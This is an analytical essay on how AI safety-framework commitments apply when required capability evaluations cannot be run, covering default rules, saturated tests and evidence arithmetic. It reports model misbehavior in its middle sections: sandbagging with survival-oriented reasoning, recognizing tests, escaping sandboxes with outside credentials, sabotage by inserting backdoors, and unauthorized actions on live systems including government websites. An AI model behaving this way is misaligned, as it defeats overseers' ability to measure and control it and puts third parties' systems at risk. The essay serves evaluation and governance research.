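# How safety commitments should be treated when the required evaluation cannot be performed

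## Safety commitments that depend on a measurement

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it watches for in its models and what it will do if a model has them. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Most frameworks rely on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. The condition is usually that a model reaches a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the commitment requires action. The action is usually to add safeguards, which are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model, such as misuse filters, monitoring, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run).

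The developer runs evaluations, which are tests or studies, to learn whether a model has reached a threshold. The safety commitment therefore depends on a measurement. Sometimes nobody can make that measurement, and then it is unclear what the developer has to do.

### From voluntary policy to partial legal duty

The first frameworks date from late 2023. Anthropic (2023) put its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous biological materials. A week later METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that had advised Anthropic, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a general account of the idea. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December.

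METR thought that such policies could appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Development would stop where testing found dangerous capabilities and continue where it did not. METR added, in parentheses, that the evaluations had to be accurate enough.

Governments took up the idea in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, where 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company sets thresholds for intolerable risk, assesses whether its models have breached them, and in extreme cases does not develop or deploy a model. The text ends with the statement that it "should be possible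 to assess whether thresholds have been breached." It has no clause for cases where this is not possible, only a general allowance for companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly.

In September 2024, Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea, set out the general theory in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, published by the Carnegie Endowment. He regarded the voluntary policies as prototypes. Companies would try them first, standards bodies and outside auditors would follow, and regulators would then write rules based on what had proved practical, perhaps in about two years.

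By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe in it how they define and assess their thresholds. Anthropic (2026) cites New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as further examples of governments starting to require frameworks. A developer that cannot run a test it has promised may therefore face legal problems as well as embarrassment.

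### One model from test to release

A hypothetical developer has a new model, M, and has promised not to release any model that can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon until strong misuse filters and strong protection for the weights are in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar "High" biological threshold. It defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background and compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021.

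The developer cannot test for this ability directly. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper describes the ideal experiment, which would give determined people without expertise some basic equipment and the model, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and see whether they do better than a control group without the model. Nobody is going to run that experiment, so the developer instead asks M a few hundred questions about the laboratory work involved, including how to fix procedures that have gone wrong. Before the test, the developer sets an indicative threshold, a score that it will treat as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Suppose that score is 60 percent.

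M scores 74 percent. This does not prove that M could guide a novice through the whole process, since it might have memorized similar questions or be good at answering questions but bad at teaching. A score of 20 percent would have been easier to interpret, because the questions are easier than the real task and a model that fails them is unlikely to manage it. The developer therefore looks for better evidence. OpenAI calls this stage a "deep dive" and gives examples such as human experts trying to get dangerous help from the model and outside parties running laboratory studies. Suppose the experts who work with M report that it gets novices past the steps where they usually fail, and an internal committee concludes from the report that M has crossed the threshold.

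Now the "then" part of the promise applies. The developer trains M to refuse dangerous requests, adds a monitoring system that catches what the refusals miss, and tightens access to the weights. It also hires people to attack these safeguards, because a filter that a patient user can bypass would not do what the developer promised. The attackers fail, the committee recommends release, the company's leadership agrees, and M goes on sale. If the attackers had succeeded, the developer would have had to withhold M and improve the safeguards.

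This requires two measurements, one of what M can do and one of how well the safeguards hold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes the same sequence in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) as a capability threshold followed by a threshold for acceptable deployment. Below, "capability threshold" refers only to what the model can do.

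### The parts of a commitment

The promise about M looks like a single sentence, but it has four parts, and a missing evaluation affects each of them differently.

The duty to evaluate settles which models the developer must test and when. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to test during training after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power that training would have needed without any improvement in methods), and also every three months. It designed the tests to leave a buffer of about sixfold between the warning and the real danger. A model that falls just short of the warning at one test can grow fourfold before the next and still be inside the buffer, but if the developer misses a test, the model can grow sixteenfold, which is well outside it. Some frameworks have no such schedule, which makes it harder to accuse a developer of missing a test. In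 METR's tally, nine of the twelve frameworks say when or how often evaluations take place. xAI's is among the three that do not, although it does have capability thresholds.

A threshold is normally defined by what a model could do in the world, not by its test scores. In Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment example, a model crosses the threshold if it gives a malicious actor with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. A model can meet that threshold whether or not anyone has checked. But a developer can also write the test into the threshold. In 2023, Anthropic defined the early signs of autonomous replication ability as a 50 percent success rate on a listed set of tasks. If those tasks become useless as a test, the developer loses both its evidence about the ability and its definition of the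 threshold.

A safety commitment also depends on what evidence counts and who weighs it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and makes a judgment on everything available, so a score above the indicative threshold does not settle the matter alone. When an evaluation is missing, it matters most whether the commitment applies only once the developer has ruled a capability in, by showing with enough confidence that the model has it, or applies until the developer has ruled it out, by showing with enough confidence that the model does not. The first kind has no effect for as long as there is no good test, while the second is in force from the start. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes a commitment of the second kind, under which the company must apply stronger safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, and also if the company has not yet determined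 that the model is far enough below it. OpenAI's 2025 text refers to systems that "reach" a threshold, which sounds more like ruling in. Practice can be stricter than the wording, however. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it could not rule out the highest level of hacking ability in an upcoming model, Astra, and that it was pausing any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

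The last part of the commitment is the duty that applies if the model crosses the threshold. For M, this was a set of safeguards before release, but it can also be a halt to deployment or development. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

### Two meanings of "met"

People use "met" for both thresholds and commitments. A model has met a threshold when it has the dangerous ability, and a developer has met its commitment when it has done what it promised. Either can happen without the other. M can cross the threshold while its developer keeps every promise, as in the story above. A developer can also break its commitment by never running the test, even if M is harmless.

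The two meanings were confused in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to the model, partly because it had done clearly better than an earlier model on some related tasks. The company called the step precautionary and said it had not determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had, and whether the difference meant that the company had technically not broken an earlier promise.

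It is fair to ask whether a model "treated as ASL-3" counts as an ASL-3 model, because reaching a level can trigger more than one duty. Under the 2023 wording, Anthropic also had to define its evaluations for the next level, ASL-4, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. If the model counts as ASL-3, that duty falls due along with the safeguards; otherwise, a developer can apply the safeguards in full and still say that the other duty has never arisen.

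A missing evaluation raises two questions. Did the developer break its duty to evaluate, or does it have an excuse? And must it now apply the safeguards?

Suppose the expert study of M never took place. If the developer forgot to commission it or did not want to pay for it, the developer broke its duty. If the developer tried hard, but a proper study would have taken nine months and the model would have been out of date before the results came in, it has at least an arguable excuse. (Anthropic reports a difficulty of this kind with laboratory trials in biology.) But M is just as dangerous or harmless either way, and an excuse does not protect anyone from it. Whether the developer owes the safeguards is therefore a separate question from whether it is to blame for the missing study.

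### Possible answers when the evaluation is missing

A default rule determines what happens when the required evidence is missing. The strict and lenient defaults in the table below are the simplest, and the other rows are ways to avoid choosing between them. In each row, M has scored 74 percent on the quick questions, the framework requires the expert study before any decision about the threshold, and nobody can carry out the study before the planned release.

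| Answer | Status of the threshold | What it means for M |
|---|---|---|
| Strict default | Counts as crossed | The developer owes the filters and the protection of the weights, just as if the study had found the ability. It may release M once they work. |
| Lenient default | Counts as not crossed | The developer may release M with its ordinary protections. It owes nothing more unless later evidence shows the ability. |
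| Substitute evidence | Depends on other evidence | The developer decides by something else, such as a proxy evaluation (a test of something related to the capability), expert opinion or results from a similar model. M gets the treatment which that evidence supports. |
| Suspension of the duty | Left open | The duty to apply the extra safeguards is on hold until someone can do the study. The developer may release M in the meantime. |
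| Suspension of permission to proceed | Left open | Permission to release M is on hold until someone can do the study, even if the safeguards are ready. |

A lenient default and a suspended duty look the same to customers, who get the same M on the same day with the same protections. They differ in what the developer has said. Under a lenient default, the threshold counts as not crossed, so the matter is closed unless new evidence turns up. A suspended duty remains, and the developer has to return to it as soon as the study becomes possible.

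The strict default and a suspended permission are both cautious, but they ask for different things. A developer under the strict default can buy its way out with good safeguards and need never learn what M can do. If its permission to proceed is on hold, safeguards do not help, and only the measurement will release the model. (This is also why the bare word "suspension" causes trouble. A company that announces it has "suspended" a commitment and a company that has suspended a launch have done nearly opposite things.)

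Unlike the other rows, substitute evidence can also be inconclusive. If the experts disagree about M, or the proxy evaluation gives a middling score, the developer still needs one of the other answers.

None of the five answers settles whether the developer broke its duty to evaluate. A developer could apply every safeguard the strict default requires and still have to explain why it never ordered the study.

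The developer might also rewrite the commitment, for example by replacing the threshold with one it knows how to test. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for updates, so a developer can usually do this without technically violating its policy. But people who relied on the old wording may well say that it has not kept its original promise.

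## Why a required evaluation cannot be performed

In the example of M, the developer had no time for the expert study. Real developers have run into several other obstacles, which differ in how much evidence they leave behind, whether waiting would help, and how easily the developer could have avoided them.

### No test exists

OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability in its framework only if the capability meets five criteria. One is that OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely follow the potential for harm. Some capabilities that do not meet all five go onto a separate list, the Research Categories, for which OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests but sets no High or Critical thresholds. This list includes autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep running, by illegal means if necessary. It also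 includes long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long sequence of actions toward a harmful result without human direction. Both belonged to a tracked category until April 2025, when OpenAI moved them because it considered the threat models too immature.

A framework may leave a capability out of its binding commitments because no test for it exists. A default rule then has no threshold to apply to.

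Whether a test exists also depends on one's standards. Anthropic's 2023 policy listed tasks for autonomous replication, while two years later OpenAI did not think the subject was ready for thresholds. Writing a list of tasks is easy, but it is much harder to show that a model that passes them could cause the harm in practice and that a model that fails them could not.

Without a test, the developer still has results on the component skills and expert opinions about what else a model would need. This evidence will not improve with time alone, because somebody has to build the test. A developer has a decent excuse for not having one if it can show failed prototypes, but not if it named the danger years ago and has no work on a test to show. OpenAI promises to publish summaries of its findings on the Research Categories where feasible, which would give outsiders some way to judge whether it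 has tried.

### Nobody has said which score matters

A developer can also run a test, publish the numbers and still be unable to say whether the model crossed the threshold, because nobody decided beforehand what result would count. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi made this complaint about Anthropic's biology testing of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In one exercise, participants had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model's help, either on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or on rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 people in the bacteriophage group said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated it would take 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without it, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

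Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its second biology threshold. thezvi agreed, but asked what higher number would have changed the decision, and whether 30 working days or a feasibility score of 5 would have been enough.

The developer has to answer that question before the test, since more data would not answer it, and doing so takes little effort. OpenAI did this for TroubleshootingBench, a biology test described in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Twelve scientists with PhDs took the test, and OpenAI set the indicative threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4 percent. That threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since nothing about biological weapons changes at that score, but publishing it makes it harder to change once the result is known.

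A fixed number makes it clear what two sides disagree about, but it does not always settle the disagreement. Anthropic's threshold for AI research involves a doubling of its rate of progress, and the company said it believed that internal use of Mythos 5.2 had a smaller effect than that. thezvi cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and objects that nobody can rule out a doubling on those figures.

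### Models have outgrown the test

By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly. Once an evaluation is saturated, it can no longer produce a convincing failure, which is the result a developer most wants. When models still failed such tests, Anthropic could argue that the risk was low. It says that it can no longer make that argument strongly, and that high scores on these tests do not make a strong case for high risk either.

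Cybersecurity tests also become too easy as models improve. OpenAI used to report how its models did on hacking puzzles at high school, college and professional level, and now reports only the professional ones. It keeps adding scenarios to its Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 10 of the 11 older scenarios but 2 of the 4 new ones. Without the new ones, the test would have had only one scenario that the model failed.

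New tests soon become too easy for the latest models. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a harder test that the security firm Irregular ran for OpenAI. Nine months later, thezvi reported that Mythos 5.2 had made substantial progress on that test and called another test, ExploitBench, essentially saturated.

Waiting makes saturation worse, because the next model will probably score higher. But developers can usually predict saturation from their own results. OpenAI's pass rate on the Cyber Range rose from 53 percent with GPT-5.2-Codex to 80 percent with GPT-5.3-Codex, so the test will clearly need replacing soon. A developer that has only saturated tests at release has probably ignored such a trend. Developers deserve more leniency in biology, where the next harder test after a set of questions is often a laboratory study with human participants.

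### The study takes longer than the interval between models

Anthropic's laboratory trial in biology had this problem, and one of OpenAI's thresholds has a similar one. OpenAI's framework gives two alternative signs that a model has reached the highest level for AI self-improvement. One is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The other, which OpenAI labels a lagging indicator, is that the model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (for instance, in four weeks), and that this pace holds for several months. If "several" means three, the model OpenAI set out to measure will be about three generations old by the time the measurement is complete.

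Anthropic admits to a related difficulty in a filing for its planned stock market listing, which thezvi quotes. The company says it has in the past identified a significant acceleration in its development only after it happened.

A finished study of an older model still provides some evidence about its stronger successor. If the older model gave novices real help, the successor presumably does too, unless the developer has removed the ability. But if the study found that the older model gave no real help, the successor might still do so.

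Waiting helps in this case, because the study will eventually end, but only if the developer holds back the successor until then. The gap comes as much from the release schedule, which the developer sets, as from the length of the study. The developer can also start the study earlier, on an unfinished version of the model, but that version may differ from the one released. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released, so its results do not describe the released model exactly.

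### Nobody can trust the result

Sometimes the developer has a test, a pass mark and enough time, but the score may not reflect what the model would do outside the test.

One reason is that models recognize tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model with stricter filters) said they suspected they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did. *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*, from the Austrian outlet news.at, cites Anthropic's technical report as finding possible signs of such suspicion in up to 43 percent of the automated behavior checks. That figure is a maximum, and some of the signs may not reflect actual suspicion, but the count could also be too low because a model might suspect a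 test without writing this down.

This makes good results hard to interpret. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off test environment), where most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. The models may have become better behaved, or they may only have become better at spotting tests, and the percentages alone cannot show which. Anthropic therefore also draws on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testing and interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings. The transcripts seem especially valuable because they come from real work.

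Another reason is that a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex for this. In question-and-answer tests in subjects such as biology and chemistry, the model sometimes held back, even when the prompt gave it no explicit goal to protect. In some cases its written reasoning was about avoiding restrictions on its deployment, or "optimizing for survival." OpenAI's account doesn't include how often this happened, which determines how much it matters. If a model deliberately answers two questions in a hundred wrong, its score falls by two points, which changes the conclusion only near the threshold.

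Apollo also measured how well GPT-5.3-Codex could sabotage AI research when told to. The model had to compromise another model through further training, for example by inserting a backdoor or making it sandbag. Counting the best of ten attempts, its mean score was 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The tasks were short and sandboxed, and they did not test whether the model could hide its sabotage from realistic monitoring. Though the model scored well at sabotage, Apollo found that it rarely acted covertly without being told to.

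If a model sandbags, OpenAI plans either to find a method that brings out its full performance or to assume a conservative upper bound. OpenAI's treatment of refusals shows how such a bound works. On one biology test, GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30 percent of the time, while GPT-5.2-Codex did so 0.1 percent of the time. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts these responses as successes, so a model that answers half the questions correctly and refuses 30 percent would score 80 percent. This works because refusals are easy to see, whereas a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. A developer that counted every wrong answer as correct would give every model a perfect score. To set a useful bound, the developer needs an independent estimate of how often the model sandbags.

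A model that has seen the answers creates the opposite problem. Its score may be too high, although a low score is still informative. Developers should expect this problem when they use questions anyone can find online, and they can largely prevent it. OpenAI wrote one set of biology questions with the firm Gryphon Scientific and never published it. For TroubleshootingBench, it asked scientists to write up procedures they had used themselves and to change several steps if a procedure came from a publication.

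Faults in the test environment can also inflate a score. In one Cyber Range scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to crack faulty encryption to get a password, but it found the password in the traffic of a logging service that OpenAI had exposed by mistake. OpenAI fixed the environment, and the model then found the intended weakness. There is no such simple fix when a model recognizes that it is being tested, and waiting is unlikely to help if newer models keep getting more suspicious of tests. It would be harsh to call the developer negligent for this, unless the tests were so artificial that any capable model would notice.

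### The test is dangerous to run

In several incidents from April 2026 onward, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real-world systems during cybersecurity testing. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted its own while it strengthened its defenses. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards because the researchers wanted to see the models' full capabilities. Capability tests often require removing safeguards, which makes them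 riskier than ordinary use.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further cases of models taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It still restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, describes a narrower restriction on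 some types of internet access during testing. Under either description, the measure limits how Anthropic tests models and does not suspend a duty to apply safeguards or permission to release a model.

The decision whether to allow live internet access matters most for testing abilities that involve the open internet. A proper test of autonomous replication would have a model try to obtain money and computing power from real providers, and a test of long-range autonomy might have it deal with real strangers. Part of OpenAI's biology testing examines whether a model can order materials online, and a developer without live access would have to test this on a mock shop. Written biology questions can be tested offline with little or no loss.

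Hacking tests can be run offline, but the results can be hard to interpret. OpenAI designed one Cyber Range scenario for a model that could browse the web, because the attack relied on a vulnerability from 2025. GPT-5.3-Codex solved it offline by probing the service directly, but if it had failed, nobody would have known whether a web search would have made the difference. Offline networks can also make a test too easy. OpenAI concedes that its own contain fewer distractions than a real network and lack defenders who might interrupt an attack.

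Waiting helps here if the developer uses the time for repairs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. The Tribune reports that when Anthropic tried its detection and blocking tools on the cases disclosed in October, the tools stopped all of them. That is encouraging, though known cases are easier to catch than new ones.

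Anthropic could have prevented the accidental internet connection by checking the test environment beforehand. But a live test can put other people's systems at risk even when it is configured as intended. eSecurity Planet reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 network access with the model's cyber safeguards off, and that the model took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The institute found no resulting harm.

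### The knowledge is classified, or access is missing

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its Research Categories in 2025. It explained that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but much of the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, and the law controls both the information and the equipment. It concluded that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context." Staff without clearance would struggle to write the right questions and could not reliably mark the answers.

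OpenAI can still test whether its models refuse dangerous requests about weapons, but this measures a safeguard rather than the models' underlying ability. OpenAI also points to physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, which are a reason to think the overall risk is lower regardless of a model's ability. Neither the refusal tests nor the barriers show how much a model would help a group that already had the material.

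OpenAI cannot fix this by waiting or by spending more on its own tests. A government would have to supply people who have security clearance, or do the testing itself. The company can ask for help, and it says it will consult US national security officials about how to assess these risks. If it never asked, it would be partly responsible for the missing evaluation.

The situation is different when the developer controls access to the model. thezvi inferred from METR's comments on Mythos 5.2 that METR had not been able to run many tests, and some of those comments passed on what Anthropic had reported about the model. If an outside evaluator needs more time with a model, or a different version of it, the developer can often provide this within days. A framework that requires independent evaluation should not excuse a lack of access that the developer caused. OpenAI's promise to work with outside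 evaluators on deeper capability testing applies only "when available and feasible," which gives OpenAI some room not to do so.

### Inability and neglect

A missing measurement is a case of neglect if the developer could have obtained it with reasonable effort in the time it had, and a case of inability otherwise. It is usually inability when the evaluation requires classified knowledge, and usually neglect when no pass mark was set. For most other causes, the answer depends on what the developer did.

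Some evaluations are incomplete for mundane reasons. CVE-Bench is a public test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in web applications. OpenAI ran only 34 of its 40 challenges because it had trouble getting the rest to work on its infrastructure. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent on those 34, so its score on all 40 would have been between about 77 and 92 percent, depending on the missing six. More engineering time would presumably have closed this gap. The gap did little harm because OpenAI applied its stronger cyber safeguards to the model anyway. But if the decision had depended on a pass mark of 85 percent, the incomplete result could not have settled it.

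A gap can also change from one kind to the other. When Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations in July, it was right not to continue, and for a while it could not test safely, but a preventable mistake had put it in that position. Conversely, nobody can blame a developer for lacking a test that no one knows how to build, but the excuse gets weaker with every model it releases without having tried to build one.

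It therefore helps to ask when the developer learned that the measurement would fail and what it did next. Dated plans, budgets, requests for access and failed prototypes can help answer this, but the developer holds most of these records and has an obvious reason to describe neglect as inability. An excuse is easier to check if it comes with a deadline. Anthropic's restrictions on live internet access are meant to end once there are reliable safeguards and monitoring, but The Tribune mentions no date. If the restrictions are still in place a year later, outsiders could fairly ask what Anthropic has done to meet that condition.

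## How much evidence shows that a capability is present or absent

Even when every test runs as planned, a developer may not know whether its model has crossed a capability threshold. A test can give good evidence that a model lacks an ability but only poor evidence that it has it. How much evidence is enough depends on how burdensome the safeguards are and how much harm they would prevent.

### Ruling in and ruling out

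To show that a model has a capability, a developer needs a result that a model without the capability would be unlikely to produce. Showing that the capability is absent requires a result that a model with it would be unlikely to produce. For example, a model that cannot name the standard equipment in a biology laboratory almost certainly cannot guide a novice through making a weapon. But naming the equipment correctly does not show that the model could guide the novice, since any supplier's catalog lists the same equipment.

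In other tests, success is stronger evidence than failure. If novices make a harmless virus from scratch with M's help, and similar novices without M fail, M very probably has an ability close to the dangerous one. If both groups fail, M may still have the ability, because the novices using M may have been clumsy or asked the wrong questions.

In the system card published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Anthropic divides its evaluations of the models into rule-out and rule-in evaluations. Most were rule-out evaluations, in which a poor score shows that the model is below the threshold. Rule-in evaluations are much more difficult to run because they require consistent success on harder tasks and usually need human participants.

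An indicative threshold has the same asymmetry. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group may close the matter if a model stays below the indicative thresholds. If the model exceeds them, the group can declare the capability threshold crossed or ask for a deep dive. Closing the matter is sensible only if capable models reliably exceed the indicative threshold. If OpenAI set that threshold too high, the group would rule out capabilities that the models have.

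On two long virology tasks, which cover workflow design and the laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen, Anthropic treats a score below 50 percent as ruling the capability out and a score above 80 percent as ruling it in. Scores in between call for more evaluation. With five attempts at each task, Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one and 72 percent on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 percent, both between the two thresholds. Anthropic still released Sonnet 4 with its ordinary protections because the model had done clearly worse than Opus 4 on other tests.

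A model can fall in the gap because its ability is middling or because the test is poor at distinguishing capable models from incapable ones. Running the same test more times does not help in either case.

### A worked example

Suppose the developer of M thinks, before any testing, that M has a 30 percent chance of having the capability. Suppose also that models with the capability pass a certain test 95 percent of the time and models without it pass 60 percent of the time.

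Imagine 1,000 models like M. Of these, 300 have the capability, and 285 of the 300 pass. The other 700 lack it, but 420 of them pass as well. That makes 705 passes, of which 285 come from capable models, so the probability that a model that passes is capable is

0.30 × 0.95 / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.285 / 0.705 ≈ 40 percent.

Only 15 of the 295 failures come from capable models, so a fail lowers the probability that a model is capable to 15 / 295, or about 5 percent.

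A pass raises the probability that a model is capable only from 30 to about 40 percent. Although 95 percent of capable models pass the test, so do 60 percent of incapable ones, so a capable model is only about 1.6 times as likely to pass. A fail is stronger evidence, because an incapable model is eight times as likely to fail as a capable one. If the test were so saturated that 94 percent of incapable models passed, a pass would leave the probability at about 30 percent and a fail would lower it only to 26 percent.

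Developers seldom know these pass rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that they need a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability, to measure how often their test detects it. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate, and that without it nobody can tell how much a negative result shows. The pass rate among incapable models is harder to measure because the developer must first find models that it knows to be safe.

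### When the safeguards are worth their cost

Whether 5 percent is low enough depends on the decision. Let *p* be the probability that M has the capability, *C* the cost of the safeguards, and *H* the harm that they would avert if M has it. The developer pays *C* either way. In return, it averts an expected harm of *p* × *H*. The safeguards are worth it when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or in other words when

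*p* > *C* / *H*.

With a cost of 1 and an averted harm of 50, the decision threshold is 1/50, or 2 percent. M needs the safeguards whether it passes or fails the test, because the probability that it has the capability is 40 percent if it passes and 5 percent if it fails. The test cannot change the decision, so on these numbers the developer could skip it and apply the safeguards straight away. To get below 2 percent, M would also have to fail a second, equally accurate test with independent errors, which would lower the probability to about 0.7 percent.

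The starting probability also matters. Someone who starts below 14 percent, rather than at 30, will end up below 2 percent after a single fail. Two people can therefore look at the same failed test, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether to add the safeguards.

The developer needs stronger evidence when the required action costs more. Suppose M's developer has promised to halt development, which costs 20 and averts the same harm of 50. The halt is now justified only if the probability that M has the capability exceeds 40 percent. If M passes the test, that probability is only just above 40 percent, so the result barely justifies a halt, though it can easily justify a misuse filter.

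The averted harm is hard to estimate because it depends on the chance that somebody attempts an attack, the chance that the safeguards stop it, and the damage it would do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* estimates one part of this. Its forecasters expected that if a future laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. Even if the initial risk of a pandemic is small, the expected harm from doubling it could far exceed the cost of a filter, in which case the decision threshold would be far below 2 percent.

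### Sixty attempts without a success

Some test results are counts. Suppose the developer gives M a dangerous task 60 times and M fails every time. If M's true success rate is *s* and the attempts are independent, the probability of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *s*)^60. This probability is 5 percent when *s* is about 4.9 percent, so the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that M succeeds in no more than about 5 percent of attempts. When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same upper limit.

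This 5 percent is an upper limit on how often M succeeds, not the probability that M is dangerous. Suppose M succeeds in 4 percent of attempts, which 60 failures do not rule out. An attacker who can make 100 attempts and recognize a success would then have a 98 percent chance of at least one, so M would certainly be dangerous despite its low success rate. If each attempt took half a year in a laboratory, the same rate might matter very little.

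To turn the count into a probability that the model is dangerous, the developer needs a starting probability and an estimate of how often a dangerous model would succeed. Suppose a dangerous model succeeds in 5 percent of attempts and a harmless one never does. Sixty failures then lower a starting probability of 30 percent to about 2 percent, but they lower one of 90 percent to only about 29 percent. If a dangerous model succeeds in 1 percent of attempts, the same 60 failures lower a starting probability of 30 percent to only about 19 percent.

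The calculation also requires the 60 attempts to be independent, and 60 rewordings of a few questions are not. If the prompts come in related groups of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the standard correction that Kaur describes reduces 60 attempts to the equivalent of about 32 independent ones, which raises the limit to roughly 9 percent. If an expert sends a hundred messages and adapts each to the last reply, they count as one attempt.

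That one attempt may still provide strong evidence. Kaur considers an expert campaign that would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If a dangerous model gave a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable model once in 2,000, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless answers to provide the same evidence. These rates are illustrations, but the comparison suggests that a developer short of time should spend it on tests that sharply separate dangerous models from safe ones rather than on longer lists of questions.

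Longer lists of prompts soon become impractical when failures are rare. Kaur calculates how many clean answers would reduce the odds of danger a hundredfold, again comparing a dangerous model with one that fails half as often. The developer needs 915 if the dangerous model fails once in 100 prompts, and more than 92,000 if it fails once in 10,000. The result applies only to prompts like those in the test, and real attackers have no reason to stick to those.

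### Claude Opus 4 and the "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without finding that the model had crossed the threshold. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg asked how exactly the company had reached that decision. Much of the answer lies in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which required the company to show that a model was "unlikely to reach" a threshold, barring surprising advances in widely available ways of improving a finished model. Anthropic had to map the likely routes to harm, run tests on them, and demonstrate that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results, even from a version without safety training. It also had to forecast how much scores would rise before the next round of tests as a result of further training and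 better techniques.

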